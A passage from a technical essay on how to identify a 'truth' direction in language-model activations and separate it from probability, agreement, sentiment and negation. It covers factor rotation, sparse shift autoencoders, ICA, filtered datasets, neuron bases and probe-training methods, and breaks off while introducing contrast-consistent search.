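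They propose training on the differences between pairs of texts. Their Sparse Shift Autoencoder tries to reconstruct each difference from as few concept changes as possible. Unlike with matched pairs, nobody has to know which concepts changed, and several may change at once. They prove that the method recovers the concept changes and the loading vectors, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

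- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The loading vectors of the concepts that change are linearly independent.
- For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, a change in each of the other concepts.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, with no value or exact ratio occurring more than a negligible share of the time.

The third condition allows correlated concepts. For truth and probability, it requires some pairs in which only truth changes and some in which only probability changes. The proof then shows that mixing the concepts would increase the average number of changes per pair. For example, the alternative description in the previous section keeps truth but replaces probability with the part of it that truth does not predict. When only truth changes, that part changes too, because the prediction from truth changes while probability stays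 the same. The pair therefore has two changes in this description and one in the original.

Truth treated as a yes-or-no property violates the fourth condition, which can lead to the wrong axes when factors are correlated. Suppose that truth and the speaker's endorsement each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, with a correlation of 0.8. We can draw two sentences at random and count how many factors differ between them. The factors could be truth and endorsement, or they could be truth and the "gap", defined as endorsement minus truth, which is zero whenever the speaker judges the claim correctly.

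| What changes between the sentences | Share of pairs | Changes in truth and endorsement | Changes in truth and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Truth only | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| Endorsement only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Both, in the same direction | 40.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Average per pair | | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The second description is sparser, so the method would select it over the original. Its loading vector for truth is the sum of the original vectors for truth and endorsement, because raising truth while holding the gap fixed also raises endorsement. A third description, with endorsement and the gap, is equally sparse and would give the same summed vector to endorsement. For balanced yes-or-no factors, the method would select one of these two descriptions over the original whenever the correlation exceeds one third.

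This would not happen if the sizes of the changes varied continuously, because truth and endorsement would then almost never change by exactly the same amount. A model might well meet this condition by representing truth as a graded confidence. In training, however, Joshi and colleagues replace the number of changes with the sum of their absolute sizes, because the sum is easier to optimise. The sum stays small when the difference between the two changes is nearly zero, so it may still favour the wrong description when factors are strongly correlated. Choosing pairs so that often only one factor changes would be safer than drawing them at random.

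The published tests fit this reading. Joshi and colleagues used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and measured how well the learned dimensions correlate with the concept labels, where 1 is perfect. On pairs of simple words that differ in only one of two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, standard sparse autoencoders scored between 0.50 and 0.58, and a linear probe with access to the labels scored 0.77. The method's advantage over standard autoencoders was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the best standard autoencoder and 0.78 for the probe. On a dataset of sycophancy, in which answers flatter the user's views, it scored 0.71 and the probe scored 1.00.

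The TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that the method can isolate truth. The labels only distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, so a dimension for plausibility could score well if truthful answers sound more plausible. Truthfulness and sycophancy came from separate datasets, so the experiments didn't test whether the method can separate them. The theorem also assumes that the number of concepts that change is known. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions than that number, its agreement with the labels fell substantially, although it became better at predicting how activations move when one concept changes.

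### Independence

Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent factors, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that if activations are a linear mixture of independent factors and at most one factor has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the loading vectors are unique up to order, sign and scale. This result doesn't require labels or zeros.

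The Gaussian case shows why the shape of the distribution matters. If two independent Gaussian factors have variance 1, their joint distribution is circularly symmetric, so any rotation of the axes gives another pair of independent Gaussian factors. Classical factor analysis usually assumes Gaussian factors, and Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues explain that under this assumption the rotated model implies exactly the same distribution of the data. This ambiguity doesn't arise if only one factor is Gaussian, because it requires at least two.

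If truth and sentiment are independent and each is +1 or −1, their four combinations form the corners of a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives new factors proportional to truth plus sentiment and truth minus sentiment. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is nonzero, the other must be zero. The two sets of axes can therefore be distinguished from the full distribution, though not from covariances alone. The method looks for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, since adding independent quantities usually makes a distribution more Gaussian.

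The method can only return uncorrelated factors, and truth is not independent of probability, agreement or sentiment, although it has two values and is therefore far from Gaussian, as the method requires. For the example in the table, where truth and endorsement have a correlation of 0.8, the result depends on the measure of non-Gaussianity used. With kurtosis, a common measure based on fourth powers, the method returns the sum of truth and endorsement as one factor and the difference between them as the other. It selects the difference because that is zero for 90 percent of sentences, which gives it very high kurtosis. If the original loading vectors are at right angles and have equal length, the direction for the sum is 45 degrees from the direction for truth.

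A researcher could notice the failure, because the two recovered factors still depend on each other. The sum is zero exactly when the gap is nonzero. One could also write texts in which every combination of truth, probability, agreement and sentiment is equally common, which would make the factors independent. But this requires labels for all four factors, and with those labels one could estimate the loading vectors by ordinary regression.

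### Several collections of text

Factors may be distributed differently in different collections of text while their loading vectors stay the same. The shared part of the covariance matrix in collection *e* is then ΛΦₑΛᵀ, where Φₑ is the covariance matrix of the factors in that collection. If the factors are uncorrelated within every collection and their variances change by different ratios, two collections are enough to fix the axes, because only one set of axes makes the factors uncorrelated in both.

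If the factors may be correlated in any way within each collection, extra collections don't help fix the axes, because the same matrix *T* can transform the factors in all of them and preserve the fit. Wrongly assuming that the factors are uncorrelated is worse than leaving the axes undetermined, because the method then returns a definite but incorrect answer. For example, suppose that truth and probability each have variance 1 in two collections, and that their correlation is 0.8 in encyclopaedia articles and zero in a specially written quiz. If their loading vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only axes that are uncorrelated in both collections are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which represent truth and probability together and the contrast between them.

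Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, avoid the problem by restricting how the collections differ, without restricting how the factors correlate. They begin with one unfiltered dataset and make others by filtering it for particular concepts. A filter keeps texts whose value ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ for a concept is close to a chosen number *b*. Here *z* is the model's representation of a text, and *a* is the concept's readout vector. With *p* for the unfiltered density and *p*ᵇ for the filtered one,

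log *p*ᵇ(*z*) − log *p*(*z*) = −(⟨*a*, *z*⟩ − *b*)² / 2σ² + constant

where σ sets how strict the filter is. The difference depends on the text only through the concept's value. Any correlation between truth and probability in the original text affects both densities equally and cancels.

A truth probe can be trained on the same text filtered once for true sentences, with *b* = *b*₁, and once for false ones, with *b* = *b*₀. Subtracting the two log densities cancels the squared terms and leaves (*b*₁ − *b*₀)⟨*a*, *z*⟩/σ² plus a constant. Logistic regression fits exactly this form, so with enough data it recovers truth's readout however strongly truth correlates with probability. In the earlier plane, it would give (1, 0), while the difference in means would give (1, 0.8). Matched pairs identify the loading vector instead of the readout, so the two methods can give different directions even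 when both work perfectly.

The general theorem covers *n* chosen concepts and allows the observed data to be a nonlinear function of *z*. It needs at least *n* + 2 datasets, one unfiltered and the others filtered for various combinations of the concepts. Covering all four factors therefore takes six datasets, and covering truth alone takes three. Many earlier theorems needed roughly as many datasets as the representation has dimensions, which would be thousands for a language model. The datasets must also meet diversity conditions. For any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered on the first but not the second. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used. In simulations with two to four concepts among three to eight dimensions, the recovered values explained 94 to 99 percent of the variance in the true ones.

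Real truth datasets probably violate the conditions because their compilers select for more than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument implies that compilers also select for wide acceptance. If every filter for truth also selects for acceptance, no dataset involves one without the other, and the theorem cannot separate them. Selecting for style causes the same problem, for example when the true sentences come from an encyclopaedia and a language model invents the false ones.

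Rajendran and colleagues applied their ideas to truthfulness, but the experiment does not test their theorem. It used only one concept, so they did not have to separate truth from other concepts, and it assumed that LLaMA-7B had already learned truth as a linear feature. They started with the intervention method of Li and colleagues, which adds a truth direction to the model's activations as it answers. They replaced the fixed direction with an average of the differences between true and false answers, giving more weight to examples similar to the current question. Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA was 25.7 percent without intervention, 25.8 percent with a random direction, 28.8 percent with the plain difference in means and 29.5 percent with the weighted version. The weighted version also changed the model's predictions more than the plain one did.

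Their explanation of why averaging works also assumes that, with diverse examples, all the differences between true and false answers other than truth fluctuate and average out. Correlated factors violate this assumption, because a difference that consistently accompanies truth, such as a more cautious tone, would remain in the average.

### Axes set by the architecture

The architecture of a network can also single out certain axes. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the activation at each token separately. The MLP multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers that the nonlinear function outputs.

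Neurons can't be rotated freely because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So a network with rotated hidden units computes something different. The residual stream has no such function. Components read from it and write to it through matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices without changing the output.

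In trained models, the residual stream has somewhat preferred coordinates. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately. If Adam is the cause, the preference gives no reason to expect any coordinate to represent a concept such as truth.

Researchers now disagree about whether neurons stand for concepts. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. This view encouraged researchers to use sparse autoencoders instead. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

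In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for mixing. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job and about 7 percent had two related jobs. The figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

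Two studies from November 2026 give more direct evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Using short descriptions of the neurons, another model could predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95 percent accuracy against random text. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, and its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

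inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Within the same 2.9 percent limit on the loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, an explanation of one prediction may therefore involve a great many of them.

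If a neuron represented only truth, its input weights would provide a way to read truth, and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream would provide a truth direction. However, none of these general findings implies that such a neuron exists. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments on facts, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could recall that Paris is in France using neurons for Paris, France and capital cities, without having a neuron for truth in general.

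The standard for saying that a neuron has one job is also too loose to separate truth from its correlates. In Cammarata's example, a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and still counts as having one main job. By the same standard, a neuron that responds to true, plausible and widely accepted statements could count as having one job, even though a truth direction has to distinguish these properties. Testing such a neuron would require the same controlled sentences as testing a probe.

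Neurons do not give the residual stream a unique set of axes either. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, and each adds a multiple of its own vector to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Because there are far more vectors than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of neuron vectors can produce the same truth direction. Accuracy may also require combining neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

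### What each assumption fixes

| Assumption | What it fixes | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough loadings are known to be zero | All loading vectors and factor values, once the signs are set | Zeros beyond the minimum of 12 make a four-factor model fit clearly worse |
| Matched pairs differ only in truth | Truth's loading vector | The paired texts differ consistently in probability, agreement, sentiment or another measurable feature |
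| Few concepts change between texts, and the changes vary continuously in size | Loading vectors, up to order and scale | On test pairs that change one known concept, the method reports several changes |
| Factors are independent, and at most one is Gaussian | Loading vectors, up to order, sign and scale | The recovered factors are uncorrelated but still depend on each other |
| Datasets differ only through filters on truth | Truth's readout, up to scale and a constant | Among sentences with the same truth reading, the "true" and "false" datasets still differ, for example in style |
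| Neurons are natural units, and one of them represents truth | An axis among the hidden units of one layer | The neuron stops separating true from false sentences when plausibility and common belief are held fixed |

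## Separating truth from probability with labelled and negated statements

Most of the assumptions in the previous section compensate for missing labels. Simple factual sentences are easy to label, since anyone can look up which country a city is in, and the probability of every sentence can be computed from the model. Labels for all the relevant factors remove the rotation freedom completely. Unlabelled factors still cause bias, but negated sentences are an easy way to cancel some of it.

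### Regression on labels

Suppose that someone has recorded the values of all *m* factors for every sentence. The factor model *h* = μ + Λ*f* + ε then becomes an ordinary regression for each activation dimension, with the factors as predictors. If the noise is uncorrelated with the factors, the covariance between activations and factors is ΛΦ, so

Λ = Cov(*h*, *f*) Φ⁻¹

Unlimited data would determine every term on the right-hand side. The labels rule out rotating the factors, because rotated factors would no longer match them. The formula only requires Φ to be invertible, which it is unless one label is a linear combination of the others. Even if truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, enough data will determine a separate loading vector for each.

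It is easy to create two labels with a correlation of exactly 1 by accident. In affirmative sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", a label for whether the sentence is true is identical to a label for whether X and Y match, meaning that the city is located in Y. No amount of data from such sentences can show which label moves the activation. Negated sentences can separate the two labels. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Italy" is true, although Paris and Italy do not match.

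The condition on the noise is harder to meet, because ε contains every unlabelled factor. If one of these correlates with truth, the regression attributes that factor's effect to truth.

### The bias from an unlabelled factor

The size of this error has a simple formula. Let truth *t* be +1 or −1 equally often, and let *p* be the log probability of the sentence, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Write *a* for truth's loading vector, *b* for probability's, and *r* for the correlation between *t* and *p*. Then

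*h* = μ + *ta* + *pb* + ε

The average activation is μ + *a* + *b* · E[*p* | true] for true sentences and μ − *a* + *b* · E[*p* | false] for false ones. Half the difference between them is

*a* + *b* · (E[*p* | true] − E[*p* | false]) / 2

Because the labels are balanced, *r* = E[*tp*] is also half of E[*p* | true] minus half of E[*p* | false]. So half the difference in means equals

*a* + *rb*

Economists call this omitted-variable bias. If there are several unlabelled factors, each adds its loading vector multiplied by its correlation with truth.

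The loading vectors *a* and *b* are fixed by the model, but *r* depends on the dataset. Two datasets can therefore give different truth directions even if the model has a single loading vector for truth.

### Ways of choosing a direction from the same labels

The difference in means is one way to turn labelled activations into a direction. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the true and false groups, which reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. Logistic regression fits the weights that make the labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data, these last two methods give the same direction if the two groups are Gaussian with equal covariance.

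These methods treat an unlabelled factor differently, as the following example shows. Let *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *r* = 0.85. Suppose each dimension has independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1, and probability has a Gaussian distribution within each group.

| Method | Labels used | Direction | Angle from truth's loading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Truth | (1, 0.85) | 40° |
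| Linear discriminant analysis | Truth | (1, 0.23) | 13° |
| Logistic regression | Truth | (1, 0.23) | 13° |
| Regression of activations on both labels | Truth and probability | (1, 0) | 0° |

The two classifiers put less weight on probability here because it varies among true sentences and among false ones, which makes it an unreliable guide to truth. If the noise has variance σ² in each dimension, their weight on probability is *r*σ²/(σ² + 1 − *r*²). This weight is zero when there is no noise, because the first coordinate then gives truth exactly, and it approaches *r* as the noise grows. With a noise variance of 1, the angle is already 34 degrees. A classifier trained on noisy activations therefore uses probability as evidence about truth, which improves its accuracy on similar sentences but reduces it where probability and truth are related differently.

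When *r* = 1, the weight on the unlabelled factor is 1 regardless of the noise, and every method in the table that uses only truth labels returns (1, 1). Match and truth are perfectly correlated in this way in affirmative sentences. Changing the method can't separate them, because the dataset must also include sentences in which they differ.

This seems to narrow Marks and Tegmark's case for the difference in means. Their objection that logistic regression tilts away from interfering features holds when the goal is a loading vector and the features are uncorrelated with truth. When a feature is correlated with truth, the difference in means includes the full bias. In the example, on test sentences where the correlation is −0.63, the difference in means has an AUROC of about 0.80, while the discriminant direction has an AUROC above 0.99.

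Real datasets are too small for these limits to apply. Each LLaMA-2-13B activation has 5,120 dimensions, while Marks and Tegmark's city dataset has 1,496 sentences. With fewer sentences than dimensions, some direction will usually separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights then converges to the separator with the widest margin, which depends on the sentences nearest the boundary. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) raised the same concern about their 5,202 statements and 4,096 dimensions. They reran some experiments with only the 100 directions of greatest variance. Transfer improved slightly, but their conclusions didn't change.

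The choice of method has affected accuracy less than the theory suggests it could, and less than the choice of sentences has. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means did worse than logistic regression on the smallest LLaMA-2 model and about as well on the two larger ones, although intervening with it changed the models' answers more. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, likewise found simple supervised probes sufficient in models that represent truth distinctly.

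### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether LLaMA-2 models have one representation of truth across different topics and sentence structures. They wrote sentences from fixed templates, with little variation inside each dataset and a lot between datasets:

- 1,496 sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and the same number with "not".
- 354 sentences such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false), and the same number with "does not mean".
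- 1,980 comparisons of the form "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and 1,980 with "smaller".
- 1,500 sentences that join two city claims with "and", and 1,500 with "or".

They controlled for some obvious shortcuts. They drew the false country for each city in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be false than any other. In the "and" sentences, each half was independently true with probability 1/√2, so the whole sentence was true half the time. They also tested probes on three rougher datasets from earlier work, which include debatable sentences such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

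Writing the statements from templates did not remove the correlation between truth and probability. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. For the negated versions, it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns a higher probability to the matching country or word after "not", which makes the statement false.

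"The Geometry of Truth" uses a control dataset called "likely" to check that its probes were not just detecting probable text. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages that made no factual claim, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained to tell these endings apart should find a direction for probability. This probe accurately separated true from false statements about translations, where truth and probability are strongly correlated, but did worse than chance on datasets where they are negatively correlated.

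Probes trained on truth labels transferred much better. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller", labelled more than 95 percent of the translations correctly with every training method Marks and Tegmark used. Training on sentences together with their opposites also improved transfer. Adding negated statements about cities to the original ones helped mainly on negated translations. Adding "smaller" comparisons to "larger" ones helped on datasets that look nothing like number comparisons, and this improvement is harder to explain by familiarity with a particular word.

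These results rule out the hypothesis that the probes found only a direction for probability, at least as measured with the control dataset. They are weaker evidence that any one of the directions is free of probability, because a probe can beat both chance and the control with nearly half of its weight on probability. If truth and probability have perpendicular loading vectors of equal length, the cities dataset gives the direction (1, 0.85), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is probability. True negated translations differ from false ones, on average, along (1, −0.89). The dot product is 1 − 0.85 × 0.89, or about 0.24, so the cities direction still ranks true negated translations above false ones on average. A pure probability direction, (0, 1), ranks them in reverse.

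The control also varies only how predictable the last token is in text that makes no claims. A model could represent that separately from how plausible a claim is. If so, the probe trained on "likely" would miss plausibility, the feature that most resembles truth.

### One truth axis and four directions

Marks and Tegmark's measured correlations can illustrate how much disagreement between directions the bias formula can produce on its own. Suppose that truth and probability have perpendicular loading vectors of equal length, and that log probability has the same spread in every dataset. These loadings are invented, and nobody has measured such vectors in LLaMA-2.

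| Sentences | *r* | Half the difference in means | Angle from truth's loading vector | Precision cost, 1/(1 − *r*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | (1, 0.85) | 40° | 3.6 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | (1, −0.63) | 32° on the other side | 1.7 |
| Translations | 0.95 | (1, 0.95) | 44° | 10.3 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | (1, −0.89) | 42° on the other side | 4.8 |
| Both kinds of city sentence | 0.11 | (1, 0.11) | 6° | 1.0 |
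| Both kinds of translation | 0.03 | (1, 0.03) | 2° | 1.0 |

The two city directions are about 73 degrees apart (cosine 0.30) and the two translation directions about 85 (cosine 0.08), although one truth axis generated all four. A researcher who computed these cosines might well conclude that the model represents the truth of affirmative and negated statements separately. Pooling affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers within each pair averages the two correlations and removes nearly all of the bias.

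Keeping a single dataset and entering probability as a second label also removes the bias, but it estimates truth's loading less precisely, because few sentences are true but improbable or false but probable. The last column gives the factor by which the variance of the estimate grows compared with uncorrelated labels. At a correlation of 0.95, the 354 translations give about as precise an estimate as 35 sentences in which truth and probability are uncorrelated. At 0.85, the 1,496 city sentences are equivalent to about 415. Pooling barely increases the variance. In the pooled city data, the variance of truth's loading grows by only about 3 percent even when truth, match and probability are entered together.

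Pooling also removes the need to measure the confounding factor. A model's output probability may be only a rough measure of whatever plausibility feature its middle layers contain. Suppose that this feature has a correlation of 0.85 with truth, and that log probability equals the feature plus independent noise and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Including log probability as a label then reduces the bias from 0.85 to 0.39, so almost half of the bias remains despite the high correlation between log probability and the feature. Pooling cancels the bias from any feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation, as long as the reversed correlation is about as large as the original and both loading vectors stay the same.

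The angles in real models vary by layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements about cities, and true from false negations of them, were opposite in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and eventually aligned. The formula reproduces this sequence if probability's loading vector shrinks relative to truth's. With the city correlations, the directions are nearly opposite when probability's vector is much longer, perpendicular when it is about 1.4 times as long, and nearly the same when it is much shorter. The same calculation helps explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier did worse than chance on negated facts. Under the formula, the difference in means reverses only if the confounding feature moves activations further than truth does.

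In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for why directions fail to align. The model might have no truth feature, only features such as the association between cities and countries; it might have a separate truth feature for each type of statement; or it might have a truth feature along with others whose correlation with truth changes between datasets. They favoured the third, which they called "misalignment from correlational inconsistency" and which the table illustrates. Their argument against the first was that a feature other than truth would have to correlate with truth in all their datasets and also influence the model's answers. Common belief could do both, which weakens this argument. The second and third explanations are even harder to tell apart, because they can describe exactly the same activations.

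### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, built the effect of negation into the model. Let *q* be the polarity of a statement, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Each activation is then

*h* = μ + *t* · *g* + *tq* · *s* + ε

where μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, *g* is a general truth direction and *s* is a polarity-sensitive one. In affirmative statements, truth moves activations along *g* + *s*. In negated statements it moves them along *g* − *s*. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, and fails on negated ones if the *s* part is large enough.

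The product *tq* is the match label from before. It is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Italy. The polarity-sensitive direction may therefore represent whether the city and the country belong together, rather than a second kind of truth. This is close to what Marks and Tegmark had suggested.

Training the classifier takes four steps:

1. Subtract each topic's average activation, using equal numbers of true and false statements.
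2. Regress the centred activations on *t* and *tq*. The two sets of coefficients are *g* and *s*.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, which gives a separate direction for polarity itself.
4. Compute each statement's position along *g* and along the polarity direction, and fit a logistic regression to these two scores.

The second score lets the threshold between true and false differ for affirmative and negated statements. The final classification does not use the direction *s*. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes step 2 in reverse, as a regression of the truth label on the activations. That regression gives a readout vector, whereas the original estimates a loading vector, so two implementations with the same name can yield different directions.

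Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in several open models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They report in their conference abstract that the classifier detects simple falsehoods with 95 percent accuracy and more realistic lies with 82 percent, 12 and 11 points better than an earlier method. The realistic lies come from scenarios in which preliminary context leads the model itself to produce a falsehood. In their conference slides, they give a higher figure of 93.8 ± 1.5 percent on 52 such scenarios.

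This transfer from short template sentences is impressive, and it is better evidence for a general direction than accuracy on more templates would be. But Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that the same classifier transfers poorly to longer conversations in which the falsehood comes before the end.

### How the two directions change through the layers

Bürger and colleagues worked mostly at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-sensitive directions about equally important in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The polarity-sensitive direction dominates in earlier layers, and the general one is more important by layer 16, halfway through the model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace probably reflects a stage of the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

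The two directions' shares of the truth-related variance imply an angle between affirmative and negated truth. If the two directions are perpendicular and their squared lengths are proportional to their shares (0.38 against 0.1 at layer 7, equal at layer 12), that angle is about 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. This change agrees with the rotation Marks and Tegmark saw in an older model. The shares at layer 12 add up to only about two thirds, so there may be other directions that matter only on some topics.

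The probes from early layers must carry information about which cities and countries match, because they are nearly perfect on affirmative sentences and almost perfectly reversed on negated ones. A probe that detected only the word "not" would score 0.5 on both datasets, because one contains only affirmative sentences and the other only negated ones. So Poulis and colleagues can't be quite right to describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. The scores suggest that the model looks up the match first and takes account of "not" a few layers later.

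This change happens at different depths in different models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative and negated, true and false) and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers. At layer 14, halfway through the model, the affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. A probe along the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, whereas the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. If the affirmative and negated directions are about equally long, the polarity-sensitive part accounts for roughly 71 percent of their squared length at this layer. Halfway through the larger Llama model, the general part is already the larger one. Model size may explain the difference, since Marks and Tegmark found that true and false "larger than" and "smaller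 than" sentences separate in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but in a common direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

Vicidomini's results also show that the direction with the largest effect may not be the general truth direction. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, subtracts the false sentence's activation from the true one's, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Swapping the true and false labels within a pair doesn't affect the result, because reversing a difference leaves its line unchanged. Each affirmative pair contributes a multiple of *g* + *s* and each negated pair a multiple of *g* − *s*, where *g* is the general direction and *s* the polarity-sensitive one. If *g* and *s* are perpendicular and there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, the method returns whichever direction is longer. On mixed pairs at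 layer 15, it returned a direction with a cosine of 0.959 to *s* and only 0.157 to *g*. At a layer where *g* is longer, it would return *g*.

### Choosing the general axis

Bürger and colleagues' model can be rewritten with different axes. Let *u* equal *t* in affirmative statements and 0 in negated ones, and let *v* equal *t* in negated statements and 0 in affirmative ones. Then *t* = *u* + *v* and *tq* = *u* − *v*, so

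*t* · *g* + *tq* · *s* = *u* · (*g* + *s*) + *v* · (*g* − *s*)

The right-hand side describes a model with one axis for affirmative truth and another for negated truth. It has the same number of parameters as the original and predicts the same activation for every statement. Labelling every sentence therefore doesn't remove the rotation freedom of factor analysis. Labels fix the loading vector of each labelled factor, but they don't determine which factors to label. "True", "matching" and "true and affirmative" are all legitimate labels, and any two that are linearly independent describe this plane.

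The reason to favour *g* is a requirement from outside the data that the truth direction be the same whether or not a statement contains "not". This is sensible, since negation changes what a sentence claims but not what it means for a claim to be true. However, the requirement must be stated precisely to pick out one direction. If true statements need only score higher than false ones on average, among both affirmative and negated statements, many directions qualify. With Vicidomini's angle of about 115 degrees between the affirmative and negated truth directions, these directions fill a wedge about 65 degrees wide. If the gap between true and false must also be equally large for affirmative and negated statements, the only direction left in the plane of *g* and *s* is the one perpendicular to *s*. This direction coincides with *g* when *g* and *s* are perpendicular. Otherwise it is a readout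 vector that differs from the loading vector *g*.

Even the numerical coding of polarity affects the result. If affirmative statements are coded as 0 and negated ones as 1, the regression coefficient on truth is *g* + *s*, the affirmative direction. If they are coded as +1 and −1, the coefficient is *g*, the average of the affirmative and negated directions. Both codings fit the data equally well. The choice matters most in early layers, where *s* is long. In later layers, *s* is short, so the affirmative and negated directions nearly coincide and all of these definitions give similar results.

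The same freedom could exist for features that nobody varied. In an online discussion of the paper, Kretschmar asked whether the general axis is an elementary feature of the model or a combination of others, such as one for truth that reverses its sign in French. Suppose truth moves activations along *c* + *e* in English and *c* − *e* in French. If all the training sentences are English, the labels "true" and "true, with the sign reversed in French" are identical, and the regression returns *c* + *e* as the general direction. This is the bias formula with *r* = 1. Nothing in the English data would reveal the problem, and a probe could fail on French text as badly as affirmative probes fail on negated sentences.

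Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change of data. As evidence against it, Bürger noted that the axis had worked on unseen topics, other types of statement, the realistic lying scenarios, and sentences ending in something other than a full stop. Bürger agreed that it would take many more such tests to be highly confident that the axis is elementary, "if something like that even exists". This seems right, because each successful test rules out only one possible mixture, and the axis has been shown to generalise only across the variations tested.

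Negation helps separate truth from probability because it reverses the correlation between them. It doesn't help separate truth from a feature that reverses along with it, such as common belief. People commonly believe that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in Italy, so common belief has almost the same correlation with truth in both datasets, and pooling them leaves its full bias in *g*. The same is true of a speaker's agreement if the speaker is sincere and well informed.

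## Separating truth from sentiment and agreement

Separating truth from agreement requires texts in which someone endorses a falsehood or rejects a fact. Separating it from sentiment requires false statements that sound positive and true ones that sound negative. Burns and colleagues hoped to avoid the need for such texts. Their label-free method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, on the assumption that few other features are consistent in this way.

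### The loss in contrast-consistent search

CCS uses two versions of each question. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and exactly one of them is true. A linear probe gives the first text a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the second a probability *p*⁻. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

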